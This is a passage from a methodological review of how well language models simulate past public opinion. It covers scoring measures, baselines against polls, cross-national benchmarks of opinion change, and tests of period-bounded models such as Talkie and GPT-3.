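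Some researchers subtract the distance from 1 and call the result an alignment score. These scores can make predictions look more accurate than they are. In Liu and colleagues' tests, stated percentages had average alignment scores between 0.843 and 0.875 across 66 countries and regions. An even split, 25 percent for each answer, would score 0.88 on the Bangladeshi question in 2018 but only 0.63 in 1996. The same guess would score 0.25 higher in 2018 because Bangladeshis had become more divided.

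The same effect probably explains an odd result in *Speak vs. Know*. One model trained on almost no Mongolian text matched Mongolia's answers better than those of every other country but one. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, and the model's stated percentages were too even for every country.

### Scoring change

For full distributions, the magnitude ratio is the distance between the model's two predictions divided by the distance between the two surveys. Suppose a model predicts 5, 15, 30 and 50 percent for Bangladesh in 1996, and 8, 22, 30 and 40 percent in 2018. Its cumulative shares change by 3, 10 and 10 points, so the distance between its predictions is 0.077. Dividing by the distance between the surveys gives a ratio of 0.30, which means the predicted change is less than a third as large as the change in the surveys.

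A distance is never negative, so the ratio would also be 0.30 if the model had the two years the wrong way round. Saha and colleagues therefore measure agreement in direction separately. They treat the changes in cumulative shares as two lists of numbers, here (12.1, 32.2, 31.3) for the surveys and (3, 10, 10) for the model, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (length of the first list × length of the second),

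where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Identical directions give 1, unrelated ones 0 and opposite ones −1. The example gives 0.998, so this model has the direction almost exactly right and the size badly wrong.

The ratio is unstable when opinion hardly moved. If the model predicts a three-point change and the polls recorded a one-point change, the ratio is 3, but the one point may be sampling error. The cosine is undefined when the model predicts no change. Saha and colleagues exclude predictions of no change from the cosine and from their main figure for the ratio. These made up 10 to 56 percent of the shifted pairs, depending on the model, so a model that often predicts no change can still have a respectable median. Researchers should report the share of such predictions alongside the two measures.

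The direction of change can also be too easy to predict. Daryani and colleagues placed 40 countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to "self-expression", which covers tolerance, participation and quality of life. Nearly all the countries moved towards the secular and self-expressive corner, so a model that predicts this movement for every country will usually be right without using any information specific to that country.

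To fix this, they shuffle the years. They compute the cosine between the model's movement from each survey wave to the next and the country's real movement over the same years. Then they pair the model's steps with the wrong periods and compute the cosines again. The timing signal is the drop in the average cosine. Imagine a country that first became more secular and later more self-expressive. A model that reproduces both steps has an average cosine of 1, which falls to 0 when its steps are swapped. A model that moves the country equally toward secular and self-expressive values at both steps scores 0.71 in either order, so its timing signal is zero.

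The test needs long series, but most of the 40 countries had only three waves and therefore two steps, which can be rearranged in only one way. It also needs more than one dimension, because a single percentage can only go up or down. For a series such as approval of working wives, a researcher could instead compare the sizes of the steps to check whether the model puts the big jumps in the right decades.

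### How a model that never changes its answer scores well

If support for a policy rose from 40 to 44 percent between two surveys, a model that answers 42 percent for both years is off by two points each time, which is within the sampling error of most polls. Anyone scoring the years separately will call the model accurate, although it shows no change and so has a magnitude ratio of 0.

Saha and colleagues tested this by asking each model for percentages without naming a year and using that one answer for both years. They counted a prediction as accurate if it came within 0.10 of the survey. The unchanging answer was accurate in both years for 64 to 88 percent of the pairs in which opinion was stable and 48 to 68 percent of those with moderate shifts. The same models did worse on these pairs when the prompt named the year. The unchanging answer's accuracy fell to between 16 and 25 percent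 for strong shifts and to zero for very strong shifts (0.20 or more).

The zero follows from arithmetic, because if one answer lies within 0.10 of both surveys, the surveys can't be more than 0.20 apart. The other figures matter more for anyone reading a benchmark. Stable and moderate pairs make up 79 percent of this one, so an average over all pairs mostly rewards a model for giving the same answer for both surveys. Accuracy should be reported separately according to how much opinion changed.

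### Baselines

A simulation is only useful if it beats cheaper ways of guessing. The cheapest is an even split. Next comes the nearest available wave of the same survey, carried over unchanged. The benchmark's two examples show how differently these can perform as predictions of the later survey:

| Survey to predict | Distance from an even split | Distance from the earlier wave |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh 2018, army rule | 0.12 | 0.25 |
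| United States 1992, conflict over jobs | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The earlier wave's results are a baseline that is nearly impossible to beat where opinion is stable but predicts poorly where opinion changes, so a simulation has to do better than whichever baseline is stronger.

When there is a survey on each side of the missing year, a straight line between them is usually a harder test. Approval of working wives rose from 18 percent in 1936 to 55 percent in 1969, so the line gives 18 + 37 × 14/33, or 34 percent, for 1950. A model is worth running only if its estimates are closer to the poll results than the line's, on average over many questions. The 1936 poll has no earlier wave, and using the 1969 figure as the estimate for 1936 gives an error of 37 points. Beating that estimate proves little, because almost any model that associates the past with traditional views would do it.

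Where individual answers survive, simple statistical models are the toughest competition. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) sets out four, using data from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey:

- the most common answer to the question,
- the most common answer among people of the same demographic type, or of a broader type if there are fewer than 20 of them,
- a logistic regression on the facts that the prompt gives the language model,
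- a random forest, which combines 300 decision trees built on the same facts.

These models are fitted on half the respondents and tested on the other half. In *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025), a random forest trained on 1 percent of the data correctly predicted 71.6 percent of 384 people's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions, about as many as the best language models of early 2025. When trained on 95 percent of the data, it reached 74.9 percent and outperformed all of them. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) also found that a random forest had the lowest error on all three outcomes it examined.

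Unlike a language model, these models need real answers to the question they predict. For a question that nobody has asked, the fair baseline is a prediction from the answers to the most similar question that has been asked. In the Baltimore study, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, that method was poor at ranking questions by their average answer but better than GPT-4.1 at predicting which questions would produce the most varied answers. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested three recent language models and found that they did not always beat predictions based on how similar the questions' texts were.

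Meister and colleagues added a human baseline by paying crowd workers to guess how groups of Americans would answer. On the two datasets in this comparison, the workers' average error was 0.250, and GPT-4's was 0.204 when it stated percentages. The team was not impressed by this result, because social scientists would not base their research on people's guesses about each other's opinions.

### Whether the answers hang together

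A simulation can match the polled total for every question and still be wrong about how many people hold each combination of opinions. Suppose one poll had found that 18 percent of Americans approved of working wives and 33 percent would vote for a woman as president. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 6 percent would hold both. If everyone who approved of working wives would also vote for a woman, 18 percent would hold both. The totals are the same in both cases, so a researcher can't distinguish them by asking the model for each question's percentages separately. The researcher has to ask for the combinations as well, or simulate individuals who answer both questions.

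*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small model answer for ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives. A version fine-tuned on each group's Reddit posts came closer to most groups' totals on the World Values Survey than a version prompted to imitate the group. But the fine-tuned version was worse at reproducing which questions' averages rose and fell together across groups. The correlations between questions in its answers had a correlation of 0.09 with those in the survey, against 0.16 for the prompted model and 0.999 between two random halves of the survey. Correlations across only ten groups are crude, but both models scored far below the human figure.

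Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė made the same check on individuals in the Lithuanian audit. They gave 47 language models the profiles of 100 employees and combined five comparisons with the real data into a score from 0 to 1. The totals for each question and the pattern of correlations between questions together make up half the score. The other half comes from the internal consistency of one scale, an indirect effect of attitudes on performance, and differences between demographic groups.

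The baseline was a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that records how often people chose each answer and how strongly each pair of answers is correlated, then generates artificial respondents with the same properties. It doesn't use the meaning of the questions. *Plausible but Not Valid*, an earlier audit by the same researchers, had called this the most important comparison, because a language model that can't beat the copula adds nothing to the correlations already in human data. A copula fitted to the other 163 employees scored 0.824, and the best language model scored 0.813.

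The models typically overstated how strongly answers to different questions were correlated. The average correlation between two questions was 0.22 among the employees and 0.36 in the median model. In GPT-5.4-mini's data, attitudes to change and job performance had a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.37 among the employees. A researcher who used those data to study what makes people work well would have given attitudes to change far too much weight.

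The audit also covered 14 "decision models", which return a probability for every point on a scale and write no text. Drawing each answer at random from these probabilities brought the totals close to the real ones. But it weakened the match with the real correlations in all 14 models, by more than half in seven of them, because each draw ignores the person's other answers. For the same reason, *SCBO* (2026) criticises the usual practice of putting one question in each prompt. It groups related questions so that later answers can depend on earlier ones, although a wrong early answer can then cause errors in later ones.

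With only 100 respondents, the overall score can't distinguish the best models from real people. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored everything against the 100 employees alone, a second sample of 100 real employees averaged 0.79, and eight language models did better. They recommend always scoring a second human sample of the same size and reporting the parts of a score as well as the total. They also recommend checking the answers to reversed questions, after one decision model mostly agreed with "I usually resist new ideas", which the employees mostly rejected.

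They also found that newer models do not necessarily simulate people better. In eight of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than its predecessor from the earlier audit, and in five of those the drop was larger than chance would explain. A researcher who has validated one model against the polls of the 1930s has to repeat the validation before switching to the next version.

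## Present-day models asked about earlier survey years

Asking a present-day model to answer as the public of an earlier year takes one sentence in a prompt, so most researchers will probably try this method first. Tamaki and Littvay named it "chrono-sampling" in 2024 and tried it on the American National Election Studies back to the Reagan years. American voters of the 1980s are among the best-documented publics, so even a close match there would be little evidence of how well a model handles Morocco or Thailand. Two studies from autumn 2026 cover far more countries, and both find that present-day models describe a country fairly well but its changes badly.

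### Two predictions near the same survey

For their *ChronoCulture* benchmark, Saha and colleagues built 10,360 pairs of surveys from 72 countries. Each pair consists of the oldest and newest available surveys from 1985 to 2022 for one question in one country. Six models, including Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, generated percentages for both years.

A model might fail on a pair because it knows little about the country, whatever the year. The team therefore also asked every question without a year and dropped the quarter of cases in which a model's undated answer was furthest from all the available surveys. This left 7,767 pairs per model and makes the models look more accurate. Llama was accurate for both years on 65 percent of the remaining pairs in which opinion was stable, but on only 49 percent of stable pairs when the dropped cases are included.

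The table gives the lowest and highest values among the six models. A prediction is accurate if it lies within 0.10 of the survey result. The last two columns leave out pairs for which a model gave identical predictions for both years.

| Recorded change | Both years accurate | Each prediction closer to its own year | Median magnitude ratio | Median cosine (direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (up to 0.03) | 54–80% | – | – | – |
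| Moderate (0.03–0.10) | 44–66% | 7–12% | 0.60–0.95 | 0.21–0.50 |
| Strong (0.10–0.20) | 23–37% | 11–20% | 0.38–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 10–20% | 19–30% | 0.26–0.40 | 0.84–0.92 |

Across all pairs in which opinion shifted, each prediction was closer to its own year's survey only 9 to 15 percent of the time. In 80 to 87 percent, both predictions were closer to the same survey, which was the older one almost as often as the newer. In the remaining 4 to 6 percent, each prediction was closer to the other year's survey.

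These figures look worse than they are, because a model can predict the change perfectly and still fail this test. If the surveys recorded 40 and then 48 percent, and a model predicts 30 and then 38, its change is exactly right, but both predictions are closer to 40 than to 48. To pass on a question with two answers, the predictions have to fall on either side of the midpoint, here 44 percent. A model with the right change therefore passes only if its error in level is less than half the change. On the moderate pairs, which make up 70 percent of the shifted ones, about three-quarters of Llama's predictions missed by more than 0.05, which is half of the largest moderate change. Llama would therefore have failed most of those pairs even if it had predicted the change perfectly.

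The very strong pairs, in which opinion had moved by at least a fifth of the scale, are a fairer test. The models did poorly on these too, separating the two years in at most 30 percent of pairs.

The magnitude ratios for moderate changes are misleading in the opposite way. DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 0.95 looks nearly perfect, but it excludes the 56 percent of moderate pairs for which the model gave identical predictions. When Saha and colleagues included identical predictions, no model's median exceeded 0.46 for changes of any size. The low cosines in that row suggest that much of the movement the models did predict was in no particular direction.

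The models also predicted changes that had not happened. In 30 to 36 percent of the stable pairs, their two predictions differed by more than 0.03. Llama made several of these errors on the question about the importance of religion. It predicted too small a change in the United States, no change in Australia, a change in the wrong direction in India and too large a change in South Korea.

### What a date in the prompt adds

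Saha and colleagues asked every question with and without a year, so they could measure the year's effect. Naming the year moved 20 to 44 percent of predictions closer to the survey and a similar share further away. Depending on the model, 11 to 54 percent of answers were identical with and without the year. On average, naming the year made almost no difference, and it made predictions slightly worse for stable and moderate pairs. This makes sense if opinion hardly moved, since any adjustment for the year is then likely to be a mistake.

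The exception is the older of the two survey years in cases where opinion shifted very strongly. Naming that year reduced the error in all six models, by 0.03 to 0.05, and improved at least 1.7 times as many predictions as it worsened. Naming the newer year gave the models no consistent gain. A date therefore does give a model some access to past opinion, at least where that opinion was very different, but the gain is small compared with changes of 0.20 or more.

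Undated answers do not reliably describe present opinion. They were closest to the newest survey in only 46 to 48 percent of cases, partly because a question with four surveys has three earlier ones that an answer could match by accident. Saha and colleagues therefore calculated how often Llama would have matched the newest survey by picking a survey year at random. Llama's undated answers leaned only slightly towards the present. On questions with two surveys, they were closer to the newer one 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. On questions with three or more, they were closest to the newest 36 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent by chance.

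### Family life and politics

The models did much better on some subjects than on others. Among pairs with strong or very strong shifts, the six models were accurate for both years on an average of 40 percent of the family questions from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), compared with 22 percent of the questions on the role of government and 20 percent of those on social inequality. In the World Values Survey, the figures were 30 percent for gender roles and family and 17 percent for democracy and political engagement.

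The models also got the direction of change right more often on family, in 94 percent of pairs, compared with about half of the pairs on democracy, social inequality and work. They gave the same answer for both years in 11 percent of the family pairs and in 34 to 51 percent of the pairs on the other three subjects.

The large shifts in family attitudes were the biggest of any ISSP subject, so smaller movement does not explain this result. Nor does an inability to answer political questions in general, because when opinion on democracy was stable, the models were accurate for both years 71 percent of the time, their second-best result on any World Values Survey subject.

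Regions differ in a similar way. For stable pairs in the World Values Survey, accuracy was 71 percent in Western countries, 72 percent in the Middle East and North Africa and 73 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. For large shifts it fell to

- 35 percent in Western countries,
- 29 percent in Latin America,
- 28 percent in Eastern Europe and Central Asia,
- 21 percent in East Asia,
- 19 percent in sub-Saharan Africa,
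- 16 percent in South and Southeast Asia, and also in the Middle East and North Africa.

All six models ranked the regions in much the same order. In the ISSP data, the gap between Western countries (30 percent) and other regions (23 to 29 percent) nearly disappears, but those data contain too few large shifts from Africa and the Middle East to test the regions that did worst.

Some of the regional gap may come from the surveys. If interviewers reached different kinds of people in 2018 than in 1996, the survey results will show a change that no model should be expected to predict. This is more likely to matter among the largest recorded shifts, because such a problem would produce a large shift. The survey organisations' weights correct for some of these differences but not all.

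On this evidence, the question about working wives is among the easier ones a researcher could choose, because it concerns family life in a Western country and approval rose a great deal. A present-day model will very likely get the direction right. If it captures half of the 37-point rise between 1936 and 1969, as the better models did on strong shifts, it will predict a rise of about 18 points. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the benchmark's surveys all date from 1985 or later.

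### How far behind the present a model is

To study whole countries, Daryani and colleagues asked four models (Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.5) ten questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as God, abortion, national pride and trust in other people. The answers place each country on their map of values, whose axes run from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. The survey data cover 40 countries, each with three or four waves between about 1999 and 2023.

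When the prompt named a country but no year, all four models placed the country close to its latest surveyed position. The average error ranged from 0.15 for Gemini to 0.24 for Qwen, on a map where the typical country lies 0.40 from the centre. Without the country's name, the errors were 0.49 to 0.62, so the models contain a good deal of information about individual countries. They placed Iran most accurately and Thailand least accurately. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors.

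Adding the year of the latest survey changed the average error by less than 0.01. Daryani and colleagues note that this is partly expected, since the latest survey was taken close to "now". But adding the year also did not correct the remaining errors.

For the 36 countries whose values had changed noticeably, the team looked for the survey wave closest to each undated answer. On average, that wave was older than the latest one by 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Claude.

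It would be easy to read this as a delay, as if Claude described the world of seven years ago. The measure does not support that reading. A model cannot match a wave that has not happened yet, so every error in placement counts as lag and none can cancel it. Of the 36 countries, 22 have three waves and 14 have four. A model whose answers fell closest to a wave at random would be, on average,

(22 × 1 + 14 × 1.5) / 36 = 1.19 waves behind,

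and would match the latest wave for 30 percent of countries. Claude was 0.97 waves behind, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.25, and matched the latest wave for 36 percent. That is hard to distinguish from chance. Gemini and Qwen, at 0.67 and 0.69 waves, do favour the latest wave, and for both of them the median lag is zero.

The average distances are more informative. All four models' undated answers were closest to the latest wave and further from each earlier one, but Claude's were almost as close to the second-latest wave (0.184) as to the latest (0.180). Claude's undated answers about a country probably blend opinion from the last decade or so.

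### Whether the change comes at the right time

Daryani and colleagues then named the year of each survey wave and tracked how each model's answers moved across the map. In ten countries, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, the real survey answers moved steadily in one direction. For these countries, the median share of the real distance covered was 0.45 for Claude, 0.56 for Gemini, 0.58 for GPT-5.5 and 0.68 for Qwen. For the four countries that had barely changed, the models' answers moved more than the surveys recorded.

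The models usually got the general direction of change right. From the first wave to the last, their movement was within 90 degrees of the real movement in 83 to 92 percent of the 36 countries. Much of this agreement could come from the drift towards secular and self-expressive values that most countries shared. The timing signal, the drop in agreement when a model's steps are shuffled between periods, measures how much of the agreement this shared drift doesn't explain.

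| Model | Agreement, steps in order | Agreement, steps shuffled | Timing signal, 36 countries | Timing signal, 14 countries with four waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.404 | 0.281 | 0.123 | 0.204 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.085 | 0.158 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.049 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.003 | 0.028 |

For every model, most of the agreement remains after the shuffling, so it comes from the general drift. Gemini's remaining signal is distinguishable from zero in every version of the test. Claude's is barely distinguishable from zero, and it disappears when the team leaves out nine countries with incomplete data. GPT-5.5 shows a signal only in the countries with four waves. Qwen shows no signal in any version, although it came closer than the other models to moving countries the right distance.

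Shuffling is a weak test for countries with only three waves, so the larger signals in the last column are probably more accurate. They suggest that at least Gemini and Claude contain some information about when opinion changed in particular countries.

Six countries changed direction during the period: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Testing four models on each country gave 24 cases. Daryani and colleagues counted a success if the model turned by at least 120 degrees at the right wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Four cases passed: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan.

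The half-distance rule is somewhat arbitrary, and two more cases narrowly missed it. Gemini's simulation of Japan turned sharply but covered 44 percent of the distance, and Claude's simulation of India turned sharply but covered 48 percent. Claude's simulation of Zimbabwe turned by 150 degrees, almost exactly as the surveys did, but covered only 19 percent of the distance. In 17 of the 24 cases, the model made no sharp turn, so those cases would fail under any distance threshold.

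### Results that seem to disagree

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* compares models' answers to 75 questions with the results of the last three waves of the World Values Survey, and reports that the answers match the most recent wave best. This appears to contradict Saha and colleagues, who found that models' undated answers were closest to an earlier survey in more than half of cases.

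A model's answers can be closest to the latest wave on average, even if its answers to most individual questions are closer to one of the earlier waves, especially when there are several earlier waves. Daryani and colleagues found both patterns in the same data.

The three-wave comparison is also weaker than it looks. The prompt printed in the paper asks only how "humans may respond" and names neither a country nor a year, so it does not test whether a model can answer for an earlier time. The authors also chose the countries by how well each model matched them in the latest wave. Some of those matches will have been partly luck, which doesn't carry over to the earlier waves, so the latest wave would look best even if a model were equally accurate for all three.

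A fourth study found hardly any overall difference in accuracy between periods. In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B the profiles of individual ISSP respondents and asked it to choose each person's answers, using two survey rounds ten years apart on each of seven subjects. Llama chose the right answer 38.7 percent of the time in the earlier rounds and 37.9 percent in the later ones, compared with about 22 percent for random guessing on the benchmark. The largest difference was on work, where accuracy fell from 43.7 percent in 2005 to 38.8 percent in 2015. On religion it rose from 39.3 percent in 2008 to 41.3 percent in 2018.

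Equal accuracy in two rounds is weak evidence that Llama can simulate opinion in the earlier decade as well as in the later one. In the *ChronoCulture* tests, which drew partly on the same surveys, the same model predicted about 30 percent of the recorded change once identical predictions are included. The results are compatible because predicting individual answers is a different task from predicting change over time. A person's age, religion and politics help a model predict their answer in any decade. If the whole public then shifts by ten points, most people's answers stay the same, so a model that ignores the shift loses little accuracy. The profiles also did not state the survey year, which Llama could infer only from the respondent's age and year of birth.

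The remaining disagreement is about how much of the change models capture. On steady paths, the models in Daryani and colleagues' study captured 0.45 to 0.68 of the change, while those in Saha and colleagues' study captured 0.26 to 0.50 of strong and very strong shifts. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the studies also used different measures. Each position on the map combines several questions, so errors on single questions partly cancel. The map also tracks the kind of change that models predict best, a long drift towards secular and tolerant values.

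None of these studies kept the survey results out of the models' training data, and most of the results were public long before that training ended. The failures are therefore more convincing than the successes, because the models may have recalled some of the results they matched.

### Why the predicted change is too small

Models learn from text written over many years, much of which has no clear date. A model that has blended opinions from several decades will give answers somewhere between them, and naming a year in the prompt will shift its answers only part of the way towards that year's views. This would explain why answers to prompts that name no year match no particular survey wave, and why predicted changes in opinion are too small.

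Something other than blending must explain the direction the models took at the reversals. If a model only halved every change, its path across the map would be half as long but have the same sharp turns. In half of the 24 reversal cases, however, the model's path turned by less than 60 degrees and continued in much the same direction as before.

The most likely explanation is that the models have learned a story of steady modernisation, in which societies grow more secular, more tolerant and more equal between the sexes. A model that applied this story everywhere would do well on family attitudes and badly on democracy and inequality, where opinion has not followed such a familiar course. It would predict change in countries where opinion had stayed the same and miss reversals in others. It would also reproduce the timing of changes poorly, as Qwen does. Gemini's timing signal shows that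 a model can learn more than this story, but the story explains more of the evidence than any alternative. It doesn't explain why the simulated changes are too small, which is probably an effect of the blending.

Fine-tuning on human ratings may add to the blending. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* suggests that present-day annotators reward answers that fit present-day opinion, and developers cannot collect ratings from annotators in earlier years. None of these studies tested this idea by asking a model the same dated questions before and after fine-tuning.

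The evidence is mixed on whether thin coverage of some countries explains the regional gaps. When opinion is stable, models do no worse on the Middle East or sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere, but they should if they simply had too little text about those regions. Daryani and colleagues add that most of the countries their models placed worst have languages with plenty of text on the web, which is certainly true of Japanese. The models may instead lack text from the earlier years, or text about how opinion changed. English-language journalists and scholars have written a lot about changing American attitudes to marriage, and presumably much less about changing Moroccan attitudes to the army.

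The models may also have learned more about past opinion than their answers show. Daryani and colleagues claim only that naming the year does not bring that knowledge out. Other prompts might work better, such as one that first asks the model to describe the country's politics and economy in that year. The way of asking also has a small effect. Stated percentages are slightly too even, and if a model flattens every distribution in this way, the differences between years shrink in the same proportion. Because the flattening is slight, it can explain only a small part of the missing change.

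## Models trained on older text compared with polls

The training text of present-day models often includes the results of the polls that researchers test them on. A model whose training text ends before a poll cannot have learned the results that way, so even a modest success is interesting. The only published comparison of a period-bounded model with early polls appears to be a check that Yakura and colleagues made while preparing an experiment on something else. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on historical events and language tasks, not on opinion, and its training text ends in 1913, 22 years before the Gallup Poll began. Two older studies, which used models whose training text ended shortly before the surveys of 2020, give a better idea of what such a test can show.

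### Talkie and eight Gallup questions

Yakura and colleagues needed moral questions that would make sense both to a model of 1930 and to people today. They began with about 420 candidate wordings, some from a collection of repeated survey questions and the rest from polls that Gallup first ran between 1935 and 1969. They added 44 questions from the General Social Survey by taking the one in each subject category whose answers had changed most over the years.

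They then dropped questions about facts, predictions or the respondent's own behaviour, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. If a question mentioned something that people in one of the two eras would not recognise, they tried to name the underlying practice instead. Gallup's 1936 question about "the birth control movement", for example, became one about married couples limiting the number of their children. They also dropped questions that did not lead Talkie to produce a judgement. A sentence about how much a government spends, for instance, tended to produce the word "large". Forty-one questions remained, and the team used twelve of them, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey.

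The team rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence that described an act and stopped before the moral judgment. For Gallup's 1969 question about whether sex before marriage was wrong, they wrote "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is", leaving out "wrong" so that the model had to supply the moral word. Small changes in wording mattered. For example, Talkie treated a sentence about a woman ending a pregnancy as one about childbirth until the team added "deliberately".

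Talkie completed each sentence 25 times with a one-word judgement and then a reason. The team compared the direction of its answers with the oldest poll result for each Gallup question and found that they matched on five of the eight questions. The comparison on abortion was loose because the 1962 poll asked about a specific case, while the sentence was general. Without that question, they matched on five of seven.

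Five correct answers out of eight is weak evidence that Talkie can pick the majority side. Coin flips would get five or more right 36 percent of the time (93 of 256 equally likely outcomes). But a model that picks the majority side 80 percent of the time would also get five or fewer right about 20 percent of the time, so the result doesn't show that Talkie is bad at this either. Seven correct answers would have been hard to attribute to luck. With about 30 unrelated questions, a researcher could usually distinguish a model that is right three-quarters of the time from a coin flip, and the team had 41 questions that had passed its screening.

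The dates cause a separate problem. Talkie's text ends in 1930, but the Gallup polls behind the chosen questions run from 1936 to at least 1969. If Talkie's answer differs from a 1969 poll, it may be wrong about 1930, or opinion may have changed in the 39 years between. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that a match with the polls tells them something about the model's "voice" but does not show whether it has the opinions of 1930 right. (They label the questions "Gallup World Poll", but Gallup began that survey only in 2005. The questions appear to come from its early American polls.)

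The team did not use the poll results to choose the questions or the model's answers, so the five matches with the polls were not the result of tuning. But the paper is unclear about which version of Talkie produced them. One appendix describes the model as instruction-tuned, while the next says the historical model had no instruction tuning. The difference matters because a present-day model helped with Talkie's chat training. The 25 answers also can't be used to estimate what percentage of the public held a view, because they are repeated draws from one unspecified speaker. On two subjects, euthanasia and the physical discipline of children, the answers fell on both sides.

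### Four requirements

The check supported an experiment in which 240 people in the United States and Britain talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted that model's moral judgements. After talking to Talkie, participants lowered their rating of how much people 100 years ago valued being kind and honest from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Those who talked to GPT-5.5 lowered theirs from 5.54 to 5.39.

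An interaction that changes people's picture of the past this much had better rest on an accurate model. Yakura and colleagues therefore set four requirements for such experiments, and they apply just as well to a comparison with polls:

- Historical grounding: researchers describe the corpus and check the model's positions against evidence from the time. The comparison with Gallup was the team's own attempt at this.
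- Temporal integrity: the cutoff has to hold for everything in the finished system, including prompts, filters and chat training. Asking the model whether it knows about later events cannot prove that it does not.
- Interaction specification: researchers report how they chose the questions, prompts and answers, and what they fixed before collecting data, because these choices can create the difference between past and present that the study then reports.
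- Comparative attribution: researchers list everything besides the cutoff that differs between the historical model and the one they compare it with.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in size, style and training as well as in date. They also differ in whether they give a verdict. GPT-5.5 took no side in 94 of 300 draws, so the team restricted it to two verdicts but did not do the same for Talkie. For future studies, the team recommends comparing Talkie with the web-trained model of the same design. That would remove the difference in size, but old books and newspapers would still differ from web pages in ways other than age.

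### GPT-3 and a pandemic it had not read about

For *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) used GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 divided Americans along party lines. This let them ask whether the division was already implicit in the politics of 2019 or arose because politicians told their supporters what to think. GPT-3 is now an old model, but the study's design is still worth copying.

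The opposite division was plausible in advance. Psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and in 2014 Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola. Liberals had long distrusted vaccines made by large drug companies.

Each prompt began with a speaker who was either a strong conservative and proud Trump voter or a strong liberal and proud Clinton voter. It then described a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus, named a controversy, such as whether masks should be mandatory in public, and ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "I believe this is a", which GPT-3 completed. The team covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and ran each wording 500 times for each speaker, which produced 179,000 answers.

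Because the answers were free text, the team turned each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

score = similarity to "good idea" − similarity to "bad idea",

with other pairs of phrases where the issue called for them. A prediction counted as correct if the difference between the liberal and conservative scores had the same direction as the partisan gap in surveys from 2020. By this measure GPT-3 was right in 84 percent of cases. On 37 questions about established issues such as abortion and gun control, most wordings gave the right direction for 35.

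The 84 percent is less impressive than it would be if the 49 issues were unrelated. In the surveys, liberals favoured more caution on nearly everything, with travel restrictions an exception, so a model that had learned only that liberals favour government action on public health would get most of the issues right. The 41 correct predictions are therefore closer to a few independent successes than to 41 separate ones. The result is still good, because text from 2019 already suggested that liberals would favour more caution, while the psychologists' evidence could have supported the opposite prediction.

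GPT-3's mistakes followed a pattern. The conservatives it simulated were more supportive than the liberals of requiring proof of vaccination for flights and restaurants, and more likely to call the virus dangerous. When the team had GPT-3 give reasons, the conservatives often described the virus as a foreign weapon, while some of the liberals trusted the government and scientists to deal with it. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may mark points where history could have gone another way. That is possible, but no survey can distinguish such a case from an ordinary error.

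A partisan direction is also much easier to predict than a percentage. Suppose 80 percent of liberals and 50 percent of conservatives support a mask rule, and a model predicts 40 and 35 percent. The model gets the direction right, but its estimates are 40 points too low for liberals and 15 too low for conservatives, and it predicts a gap of 5 points instead of 30. Any error that affects both groups equally leaves the difference between them unchanged. The prompts also made the direction easier to predict, because they described committed partisans, whose views differ more than those of ordinary Democrats and Republicans.

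Adding or subtracting a fixed amount does not always correct such errors. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), the paper that introduced silicon sampling, GPT-3's estimates of the Republican vote share were too low in 2012 and 2016 but too high in 2020.

The direction of differences between groups is still a sensible first test for a model like Talkie. Around 1940, women opposed American intervention in the war more than men did, and Southerners favoured it more than other Americans did. A researcher could prompt Talkie with backstories for people in these groups and check whether its answers reproduce both differences. If they don't, there is little point in using it to estimate percentages.

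### A week of news at a time

Kozlowski and colleagues used one model for the whole country, whereas Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, made a separate one for each news outlet. They started with BERT, an early language model trained on Wikipedia and books to fill in missing words. For each of four Pew surveys between March and June 2020, they trained copies of BERT further on the previous week's coronavirus stories from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio, one outlet per copy. They compared each copy with the respondents who had named that outlet as their main source of news.

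The team rewrote each question as a sentence with a gap, for example that closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary" to deal with the outbreak. The score for an answer was

score = probability of the word or its synonyms after the news / probability of the word before it,

so it rose when a week of Fox or CNN made that answer more likely. The correlation between these scores and the share of people choosing each answer was 0.46. BERT without any news reached 0.27, and the adapted models reached only 0.19 when the team did not count synonyms. Many tests of period-bounded models will face the same problem with synonyms, since a model that completes a sentence about working wives with "improper" has disapproved without using the pollster's word.

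A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the answers. The team converted the scores to percentages by fitting a regression to the survey results, and the error was still about 24 points. A historian could not fit that regression for a period without polls.

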